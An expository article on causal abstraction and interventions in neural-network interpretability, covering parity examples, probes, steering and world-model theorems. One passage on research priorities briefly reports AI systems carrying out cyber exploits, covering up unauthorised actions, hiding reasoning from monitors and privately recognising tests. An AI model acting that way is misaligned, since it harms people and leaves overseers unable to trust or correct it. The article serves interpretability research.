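# Causal abstraction and interventions on the internal representations of neural networks

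## What does it mean to call a neural network causally opaque?

A neural network is causally opaque to people when they cannot tell which of its internal quantities produce a given answer, or what would happen to the answer if one of those quantities changed. Networks are usually opaque even to the people who build them. A network's behaviour comes almost entirely from a very large set of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts until the outputs are good, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Its builders can read every one of those numbers, but this is usually not enough to work out what causes an answer. Research on the problem borrows a method from the theory of causation, which is to change one thing and watch whether another changes as a result. Its central idea is causal abstraction, a relation that holds between a network and a short, human-readable causal model when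 matching changes to the two have matching effects.

### Units, weights and training

A neural network's units are arranged in layers. For a given input, each unit has a number called its activation, and the activations of one layer form a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The input sets the activations of the first layer. Each unit in a later layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights, one for each connection, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer is the output, which in a language model gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. When a pattern of activations carries some piece of information, such as that the sentence is in French, the pattern is a representation of that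 information.

A training program sets the network's weights. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would alter that error. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many examples. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that this procedure is not mysterious, since students in a first machine learning course often write it themselves. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that although researchers know the steps of training, they understand much less well why those steps lead to the results they do.

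The trained network is even harder to understand. Training measures error only at the output, so any weights that keep the error low are acceptable, regardless of what the network computes between input and output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers therefore design the training process but rarely understand the mechanisms it produces.

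### Causal models and interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses deterministic causal models. Such a model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a rule for each that fixes its value from the values of the others. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first, with everything else constant, can change the value that the rule gives for the second. A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies all the rules. A model without causal loops has exactly one solution for each input.

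The parity of four bits makes a small example. The inputs X1 to X4 are each 0 or 1, and the answer Y is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One causal model that always gets this right works in pairs:

- A = 1 if X1 and X2 differ, otherwise 0
- B = 1 if X3 and X4 differ, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if A and B differ, otherwise 0

On the input 1, 0, 1, 1 the model gives A = 1, B = 0 and Y = 1.

An intervention, usually written do(X = x), sets the variable X to a chosen value x, overriding its usual rule, and lets everything downstream respond. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) explains that this amounts to deleting every arrow that points into X in a diagram of the model. On the input above, do(A = 0) leaves X1 at 1 and X2 at 0, although the ordinary rule would make A equal to 1 for those values. B stays at 0, and Y changes from 1 to 0.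 Someone who merely observed that A is 0 could infer that X1 and X2 are equal, but after an intervention on A, its value carries no information about them.

### Full access, wrong variables

A neural network already fits this definition. Its activations are the variables and its weighted sums are the rules, and someone who has the weights can intervene on any unit by overwriting its value in memory. So the causal facts about a network are all available and exact, and the puzzle is why people learn so little from them.

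A network small enough to write out by hand shows why. Let four hidden units, H1 to H4, sit between the four bits and the output. Each of them adds up the bits; H1 subtracts nothing from the total, H2 subtracts 1, H3 subtracts 2 and H4 subtracts 3, and each turns a negative result into zero. The output is then

Y = H1 − 2·H2 + 2·H3 − 2·H4

On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the total is 3, the hidden units take the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the output is 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1, which is correct. The formula is also correct on the other fifteen inputs. Interventions are just as easy to calculate. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, do(H2 = 0) gives 3 − 0 + 2 − 0 = 5. This is an exact causal fact about the network, but it is hard to say what we learn from it, since 5 is not a possible answer to the question.

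This network is usefully described as counting the ones and then converting the count to odd or even. It never compares the bits in pairs. Someone who expected the pairwise model would not find A and B in the hidden layer, because all four hidden units depend only on the total, and a total of 1 occurs both when A is 1 and B is 0 and when A is 0 and B is 1. A patient reader can discover the count unaided, because the network has only 24 numbers to examine (sixteen incoming weights, four constants and four outgoing weights). A large language model has billions of weights, and its users have no list of the quantities that serve the same function as the count.

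Geiger and colleagues write that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, since its vectors, weights and activation functions account for everything it does. What researchers lack is an understanding of the higher-level principles that could guide action. Geiger and colleagues compare networks with the weather and the economy, which also consist of huge numbers of densely connected small quantities. To the extent that people understand these systems, they do so by grouping the small quantities into larger ones, such as a pressure front or an inflation rate. Networks are easier to study in one respect, because experimenters can measure and set their units with perfect precision, whereas no meteorologist can measure every molecule of air, let alone set one to a chosen speed.

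Networks are therefore opaque in this sense because we lack the right variables, and more access would not change that. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) draws much the same conclusion from the philosophy of science. It argues that a network is fully transparent as mathematics, but that its formula generally cannot be understood in terms of what the network makes predictions about. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog gives a more practical example, in which a teacher can explain every operation in a network to a class, and the students still cannot tell whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

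An explanation of a network can be intelligible and still be wrong. The pairwise account of parity is clear and gives the right output every time, but the counting network does not compute parity that way. Geiger and colleagues warn against such "just-so" stories, and much of the field's effort goes into detecting them.

### Opaque, unnamed, or wrong about the world

De Felice and colleagues call a network causally opaque with respect to a user whenever that user is not capable of understanding the inner causal structure of the network's decision process, and causally transparent otherwise. Because the definition is relative to a user, the counting network is transparent to someone who has followed the arithmetic above and may well be opaque to someone who has only the table of weights. The definition also leaves "understanding" undefined and allows no degrees, so it cannot be used as it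 stands to measure causal opacity. Experimenters need a measurable substitute, and the natural one is whether a person's causal model of the network correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

The same paper separately defines a model as semantically opaque to a user when its decisions rest on features that have no interpretable meaning for that user. The two conditions often occur together, and De Felice and colleagues hold that causal opacity partly depends on semantic opacity. This seems right, because it is difficult to trace how quantities influence each other when one cannot name them. But a person could in principle label every unit correctly and still not know how the units combine. *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* (2025) makes a similar distinction, using "mechanistic" opacity for cases where the difficulty lies in how the parts interact to produce the behaviour.

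A model is causally reliable with respect to some phenomenon if the structure of its decision process is consistent with the causal mechanisms behind that phenomenon. De Felice and colleagues illustrate the difference between reliability and transparency with a model that classifies pictures of coloured digits as odd or even. By design, it computes its answer from two named concepts, the number and the colour. A user can see that whole structure, so the model is causally transparent. It is also causally unreliable, because a digit's colour has no bearing on whether it is even. In their medical example, a model that treats "cough" and "smoker" alike as direct causes of a lung cancer diagnosis may lead a reader to conclude that suppressing the cough would lower the risk of cancer.

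Transparency and reliability do not imply each other. A network's internals might mirror the real mechanisms of a disease without anyone being able to tell. Discovering that a digit classifier relies on colour makes the classifier more transparent, even though the finding counts against its reliability. Opacity and unreliability therefore need different remedies. Concept bottleneck architectures address semantic opacity by design, because they force a decision to pass through named concepts, but they are reliable only if the causal graph among those concepts is correct.

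### Is a full explanation attainable?

Nobody has a complete causal account of any of the strongest current models, and the largest efforts to produce one have changed course. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 essay that he hoped for something like a highly precise MRI that "would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and he judged the field to be on the right track. That December, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress.

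Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms of networks fully by breaking a network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at several levels of abstraction. One reason is the need to explain why AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming less useful as a safeguard. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written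 reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

These decisions about where to spend effort fall well short of proving that full explanation is impossible. Still, two well-equipped teams pursued it for years and then shifted most of their effort to other work, which is fair evidence that it is not close to being achieved.

Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, give researchers information about a network without fully explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into text and a second copy to rebuild the vector from that text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. Because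 the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful explanation, the researchers checked their findings by independent methods. The tool reduces semantic opacity by giving a reading of what a vector contains, but it does not show which later computations use that content, or how.

The same distinction helps with a dispute from October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on interpreting individual units. The usual view was that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same unit when they run short of space. A well-known example was a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who helped establish that view, now thinks it rested on poor tools and on fixable faults in one old architecture. In preliminary audits of the language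 model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a unit, counted separately) had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unclear. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one function.

Reactions ranged from acclaim to dismissal. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of top models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be right, because the first is the share of units to which an observer can attach a sensible label and the second is how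 much of the models' workings anyone understands. Good labels would be progress, and would give causal experiments a better starting point than the field thought it had, but researchers would still have to do those experiments.

Potts, who co-wrote *Causal Abstraction* with Geiger and is sympathetic to interpretability research, reviews common objections to it in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). The most radical is that explanation cannot succeed at all, either because models become less interpretable as they improve, or because a faithful explanation grows with the system until it is too complicated to be useful. Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems designed by humans, and so ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study anyway. This reply is weaker than it seems. Networks being closed and deterministic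 gives researchers perfect access to them, but researchers already had that access. The objection about size supposes that no short list of variables can faithfully explain a large enough network. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between behaviours of the same model. Potts accepts that current approaches may fail and takes the objection as a reason to look for better ones.

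Other sceptics doubt that explanation is worth the effort. They say that engineering advances by results, and that scaling up simple systems has repeatedly beaten designs that rely on human insight. Potts answers with cases where analysis led directly to better models. For instance, close study of how language models track word order produced the encoding schemes that made very long inputs possible, which scaling alone would not have achieved. This example supports analysis in general more strongly than it supports the particular project of recovering a network's causal structure.

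Potts concedes the most on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed the problem through further training and a changed system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a study of the model's internals to predict the problem or guide the repair. Potts was writing in August 2025. In the 2026 Claude audit, internal evidence did reveal something that the outputs left out, though this was a diagnosis rather than a repair. If a livelihood depended on a model's safety, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term, and would invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

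## Why does predictive accuracy not tell us how to intervene?

Predictive accuracy is the share of inputs for which a model's output is correct, measured by running the model unmodified. An intervention changes a value inside the model, and ordinary inputs may never produce the resulting state. Two models can therefore give the same output for every input and still respond differently to an intervention.

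### Three causal models with the same answers

Take the parity function from the previous section with its answer reversed, so that it returns 1 when the number of ones among four bits is even. At least three causal models compute it:

- The adjacent-pairs model sets A to 1 if X1 and X2 differ, sets B to 1 if X3 and X4 differ, and returns 1 if A equals B.
- The crossed-pairs model sets C to 1 if X1 and X3 differ, sets D to 1 if X2 and X4 differ, and returns 1 if C equals D.
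- The counting model sets N to the number of ones and returns 1 if N is even.

All three are correct on all 16 possible inputs, so more data of this kind could not distinguish them. Their predictions differ when someone fixes an intermediate value.

| Causal model | Intervention | Answer afterwards | Bits that still matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent pairs | do(A = 0) | 1 if X3 equals X4 | X3, X4 |
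| Crossed pairs | do(C = 0) | 1 if X2 equals X4 | X2, X4 |
| Counting | do(N = 2) | always 1 | none |

Suppose an engineer has a device that computes this function and wants it to ignore X1 and X2, perhaps because those two sensors are faulty. If the device works by adjacent pairs, holding A at 0 does the job. If it works by crossed pairs, nothing the engineer does to C or D will help, since fixing C cuts off X1 and X3 while fixing D cuts off X2 and X4. If it counts, fixing N cuts off everything. The engineer can know all 16 answers by heart and still have no idea which device is on the bench. (There are other candidates too, such as a device that carries a running odd-or-even tally from bit to bit.)

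### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes this point more generally in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), which sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what seeing one thing suggests about another. Questions of intervention are about what an action will do, such as doubling a price. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse is not true. Statistics alone cannot establish what an action will do. Similarly, a drug trial cannot establish how the patients who took the drug would have fared without it, because nobody can rerun the trial on the same people in the same state.

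A theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues, which *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022) takes as its starting point, shows that data from a lower level almost surely underdetermine the answers at a higher one. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions, causal models for which the lower-level data do determine the higher-level answers, make up a vanishing share of all causal models. Extra assumptions can close the gap, such as that one variable has no influence on another, but a more flexible model cannot. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) applies the result to neural networks, which can fit practically any observational data, and finds that many networks fit the same data equally well but predict different effects of interventions.

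Suppose two causal models both fit all the data but give different answers on some share of the interventions that matter. A learner's answers must conflict with one of the two models on at least half of that share, and that model may be the true one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves that this lower bound on worst-case error holds for every method of learning from observations. More data can lower the bound only by ruling out models, and data cannot rule out a model that is wrong only in situations that never occur.

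Khanzadeh and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with labels based on shape on 26% of the edits, as often as labels based purely on hue did. The researchers then chose edits on which the remaining candidate explanations gave different answers, and needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was using. The certificate is sound only if the true explanation is among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, certificates about that unit could be invalid without any sign of it, and twenty extra random interventions exposed only 69% of the invalid certificates.

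Unlike a patient, a network can be run again on the same input with one activation changed and everything else the same, so many counterfactual questions about networks reduce to interventions. Questions about concepts are harder because an experimenter must first establish which activations represent the concept, such as harmfulness when the question is whether a chatbot would have refused a request if it had represented the request as harmful.

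### Causes in the world and causes in the network

Two claims are easily confused: that training data do not, in general, identify what causes what in the world, and that a network's inputs and outputs do not identify what causes what inside the network.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, uses a standard example to argue that predictive accuracy does not tell us how to intervene on the world. Let X and Y each be 1 half the time, and let them agree 90% of the time. X could cause Y, Y could cause X, or something else could cause both, and the data would look the same. If X causes Y, setting X to 1 makes the probability that Y is 1 equal to 90%. In the other two cases, that probability stays at 50%. A procedure that uses only the data must give the same answer in all three cases, even though the correct answer differs.

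Thomas uses this against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal by Huh and colleagues that as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Thomas argues that even if they do converge, the shared representation could not by itself determine what interventions would do, and a later part of the network would have to add causal assumptions. This is right for purely observational data, but the text that language models train on includes reports of experiments. A model can learn that a drug works by reading a trial report, much as a medical student can.

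The parity function illustrates the claim about the inside of the network without these complications, because once the 16 answers are known, there is nothing more to learn about the world. The two claims match the earlier distinction between causal reliability and causal transparency. Finding the causes of a disease requires experiments on the disease or assumptions about it, while finding the causes of a network's output requires experiments on the network, which are easier to run.

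### Can we read the variable out?

We could try to choose between the parity models by looking inside the device for A, C or N. The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. If a probe can tell from the activations whether a word is a noun or a verb, that does not by itself show that the network represents parts of speech and uses them.

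A probe can succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that a probe could do well only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the hidden-layer probe's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

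Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to identify.

Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe, which scored 74.48% on random labels. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's method attributes success on random labels entirely to the probe, but each random label is still a function of the word, and the activations carry the word's identity.

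Researchers still use the method despite this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes low selectivity as a sign that one cannot tell what a probe has used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to step-by-step reasoning, where a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. Its control shuffles labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes had positive selectivity on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

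A probe's selectivity is evidence about whether information is present, not whether anything downstream depends on it. Suppose we add two spare units whose sum is A to a network that computes parity by counting, and set their outgoing weights to zero. A probe on these units will read A without error, but applying do(A = 0) to them will not change the network's output.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) looked for cases like this in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's activations, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words after the deletions. Before any deletion, it got 94% right.

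| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after deleting the property (%) | After deleting as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

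Probes predicted phrase boundaries well, but deleting that information did not harm the model's performance. Grammatical relations were the hardest to predict, and deleting them did the most damage. However, deleting them meant removing 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. The results for fine-grained parts of speech are better evidence that the model uses the information.

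These figures are for words that BERT could see. When the word was hidden, as it is in training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, so BERT may make some use of this information. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that an earlier layer may already have used it. They report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but six properties are too few to give much evidence either way. The argument therefore rests mainly on the contrast between phrase boundaries and parts of speech.

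### Readable early, hard to steer

Much work on steering (changing a model's behaviour at run time by editing its activations) starts from the idea that if a probe finds the direction along which a property varies, adding that direction to the activations should change the property and, with it, the output. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this idea over the course of training, using Pythia, a family of open language models with publicly released checkpoints (copies saved during training). It tested six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four families of simple tasks with a designated answer.

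Xun measured three things at each point. The first was how well a linear probe could read the target variable from the activations, scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The second was how well the model's own output separated right from wrong, judged by the margin between the score of the designated answer and that of the highest-scoring alternative. The third was how far that margin moved when Xun added the probe's direction to the activations, compared with adding random directions of the same length.

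The probes scored at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own answers lagged well behind. The 12-billion-parameter model began at 0.524 and reached 0.909 only at the last checkpoint. Steering hardly worked at any stage. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along a random one. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 would cross the threshold by chance. Over training, the activations' variation along the probe's direction grew by a factor of up to 57.

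A direction can predict a variable accurately even if changing the activations along it has no effect on the output. For example, suppose one unit carries the variable plus some disturbance, and a second unit carries the disturbance alone. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the disturbance. If the next layer adds the two units, moving the activations along the probe's direction raises the first unit and lowers the second by the same amount, so the sum does not change, even though the first unit does affect the output.

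Xun's null results therefore count against one way of choosing a direction, but another direction might have worked. Xun acknowledges this and excludes trained interventions and weight edits from the conclusion. The results also call for caution because the probes were at their ceiling from the first checkpoint, so the variable may have been obvious from the wording of the prompt. In the two largest models, the measurement noise was greater than the biggest effect anywhere in the study. Both of Xun's preregistered hypotheses about when controllability begins were indeterminate, and a replication on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, gave weaker results in the same direction. Still, anyone who plans to steer along a probe's direction should test the steering rather than rely on the probe's score.

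Interpretability papers do not always distinguish prediction from intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about language models by the levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy, using refusal as an example. If activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways could also produce refusals, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak.

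In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. That figure depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use to mean "can be decoded from". Joshi and colleagues allow for this, and attribute the gap between claims and evidence more to a young field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

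They also respond to the pragmatic view, associated with the Google DeepMind team that gave up ambitious reverse-engineering, that a method needs no justification beyond success on well-chosen tasks. They argue that success on a test task matters only if it will carry over to the real one, and that it carries over only if the evidence has ruled out explanations that would pass the test but fail in use. The digit networks that rely on ink hue are an example of this failure. But this doesn't show that causal understanding is always needed. A probe used only as an alarm can be checked on fresh data like any other classifier, and its user may never need to know what the network does with the information.

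### Does better prediction favour the wrong variables?

The argument so far has been that accurate prediction does not tell us what the causes are. Liu (2026) makes a stronger claim in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, that training for prediction can favour the wrong representation.

Liu divides the state of the world into a system s, which the modeller cares about, and an environment e, which is everything else. At each step the new state is a linear function of the old one plus random noise. An encoder compresses the state into a single number, a weighted sum of s and e in which the squares of the weights add up to 1, and a predictor estimates the number's next value from its current one. Liu proves that for some stable dynamics, the encoder with the lowest prediction error is not the one that depends only on s. Adding nonlinear encoders to the linear ones cannot raise the minimum error, so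 extra capacity never makes the s-only encoder the best. The result still holds when the parameters of these dynamics change slightly.

In Liu's worked example the dynamics are

next s = 0.05·s − 0.90·e + noise

next e = 0.98·e + noise

Reading s alone gives an error of 0.174, reading e alone gives 0.100, and the best mixture gives 0.074. The mathematics is sound for this case, but the example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Liu draws from it. The best mixture lies 43.7° from the s axis, so it gives slightly more weight to the system than to the environment, although the theorem as stated in the main text requires the opposite. Its error is low largely because s and e move in opposite directions, so their sum barely varies and is easy to predict closely. The word "causal" is also questionable. Liu's "causal fidelity" measures how much an encoder reads from the part of the world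 that the modeller picked out, but in these equations the next value of s depends far more on e than on s itself, so an encoder that reads e is reading the main cause of what the system does next.

Liu then trained small neural encoders on 539 versions of the dynamics, five times each, for 2,695 runs. Fidelity, the share of an encoder's sensitivity that goes to s, averaged 0.49. It exceeded 0.70 in 2.5% of runs and fell below 0.30 in 0.6%, so the typical encoder was about equally sensitive to both parts. The neural encoders had 99.3% less error than the best linear ones, but that figure is hard to interpret because Liu describes no limit on the scale of their output, and an encoder can reduce this kind of error by shrinking its output towards a constant. The most extreme result was for linear encoders with 10 to 100 environment variables, where the best encoder ignored the system almost completely.

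A further test used recurrent networks that predicted an oscillator driven by a slowly changing environment. Liu classed 55% of the networks that had to predict both the oscillator and the environment as dominated by the environment, against 24% of those that had to predict only the oscillator. Nearly all of these met the threshold narrowly, and under a slightly stricter one the counts fell to 1 of 51 and 0 of 49. Liu puts more weight on a later change to the environment, which raised the typical error of the networks that predicted both parts by 82% and did not affect the others. Part of that rise was unavoidable, because the change doubled the noise in the environment and only those networks had to predict it.

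Liu extends the conclusion to language models without testing one. Language models differ from Liu's set-up in two important ways. A language model predicts the next piece of text, which comes from outside the model, so it cannot lower its error by switching to a target that hardly varies. It also has thousands of numbers at each layer, where Liu's encoder has one, so it need not give up s to keep e. But in language models too, the training loss gives no special weight to the variables people care about, and a falling loss is no evidence that a model represents them in a usable form.

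### The case that competence requires a world model

The best argument on the other side is about what a model can do rather than how well it predicts. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its architecture or training. They argue against a view they trace to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model.

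The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that never change. The agent can see which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. The theorem defines a world model as the list of transition probabilities, P, for reaching each state after a given action in a given state. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but its chance of achieving any goal with up to n steps must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

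The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press the button 100 times and have the door open at most k times, or press it 100 times and have the door open more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the two. For small k a competent agent will bet on "more than k", and for large k on "at most k". If it switches at around k = 30, the probability is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole world model, with an error of at most

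√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an event has a probability of one half and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about the probabilities from the behaviour of such an agent, even if it acts perfectly.

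They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, has since removed two of the assumptions by extending the result to agents that act at random and to environments they can only partly see, and has shown that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

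This result limits how sceptical one can be about what capable systems have learned. Transition probabilities describe what happens when the agent acts, so an agent that has learned them knows the effects of at least its own interventions. Anyone who says that a highly capable agent has learned only correlations has to explain which of the theorem's assumptions the agent violates. Richens and colleagues point out that this knowledge is limited. If two features of the environment always change together within a single step, an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which causes the other. Richens and Everitt had earlier found that an agent needs this further causal knowledge to adapt to a wide range of changes in the environment itself.

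The theorem does not describe the inside of the network, because the procedure in its proof uses only the agent's behaviour. Two networks that behave identically will yield the same world model, even if one simulates the environment step by step and the other looks up its next move in an enormous table. So the recovered model cannot be used to work out which activations to change in either of them. Richens and colleagues present the reliance on behaviour as an advantage, because the procedure works on systems whose weights are private and needs no probe. With a probe, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe. They add that the theorem establishes that the model exists, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

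Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set a standard closer to what someone who wants to intervene needs. They require that some simple function of the activations, such as a linear one, yields a simplified state of the world. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input yields the same state, a condition that Xun's probes may not have met. The network counts as using the model only if its output can be computed from that simplified state. Perfect accuracy is not enough, since a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of moves, and they see little point in crediting it with a model of the game. An agent that met the standard might have a direction in its activations that represents whether the door is open, which an experimenter could set. The agent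 with the enormous table opens the door just as reliably but may have no such variable to change.

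## When does a network implement a given causal structure, and how is that tested?

On the causal abstraction account, a network implements a causal structure when matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Most of the difficulty is in defining what counts as matching. The adjacent-pairs model of parity has a variable A that is 0 or 1, but a network has only units with numbers in them. A claim that a network uses A must therefore specify which units represent A and how to determine A's value from theirs. Researchers call the simpler causal model the high-level model and the network, with its units as the variables, the low-level model.

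### When do two causal models describe the same system?

The definition comes from work on science in general, where one system is often described at several levels of detail. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) begins with a case where this went wrong. Doctors once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments that changed it through diet reached opposite conclusions. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which the current consensus holds to be harmful, and HDL, which it holds to be protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart, depending on which kind they raise. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect, and no causal model with the total as its only cause can be right.

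To rule out such cases, Rubenstein and colleagues ask for two translations. One, written τ, turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. The other, ω, turns each permitted intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. There are then two ways to get from a detailed intervention to a simple outcome. We can intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the simple model. If the two routes always end in the same place, the simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one. For models without randomness, such as most trained networks, the condition is

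τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the low-level model under the intervention i, H_ω(i) is the high-level model under the translated intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, so that the high-level model makes no predictions about interventions that nobody could perform on the system.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that the original definition is too permissive, and give examples of exact transformations between models that most people would consider quite different. The definition compares probability distributions, so a convenient distribution over the inputs can hide a difference in mechanism. It also allows ω to be chosen separately from τ, so interventions that have little to do with each other can be paired. Beckers and Halpern remove the probabilities,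 let τ determine ω, and arrive by stages at constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable corresponds to its own separate group of low-level variables. They expected this version to be the most useful in practice, and interpretability researchers have since built on it.

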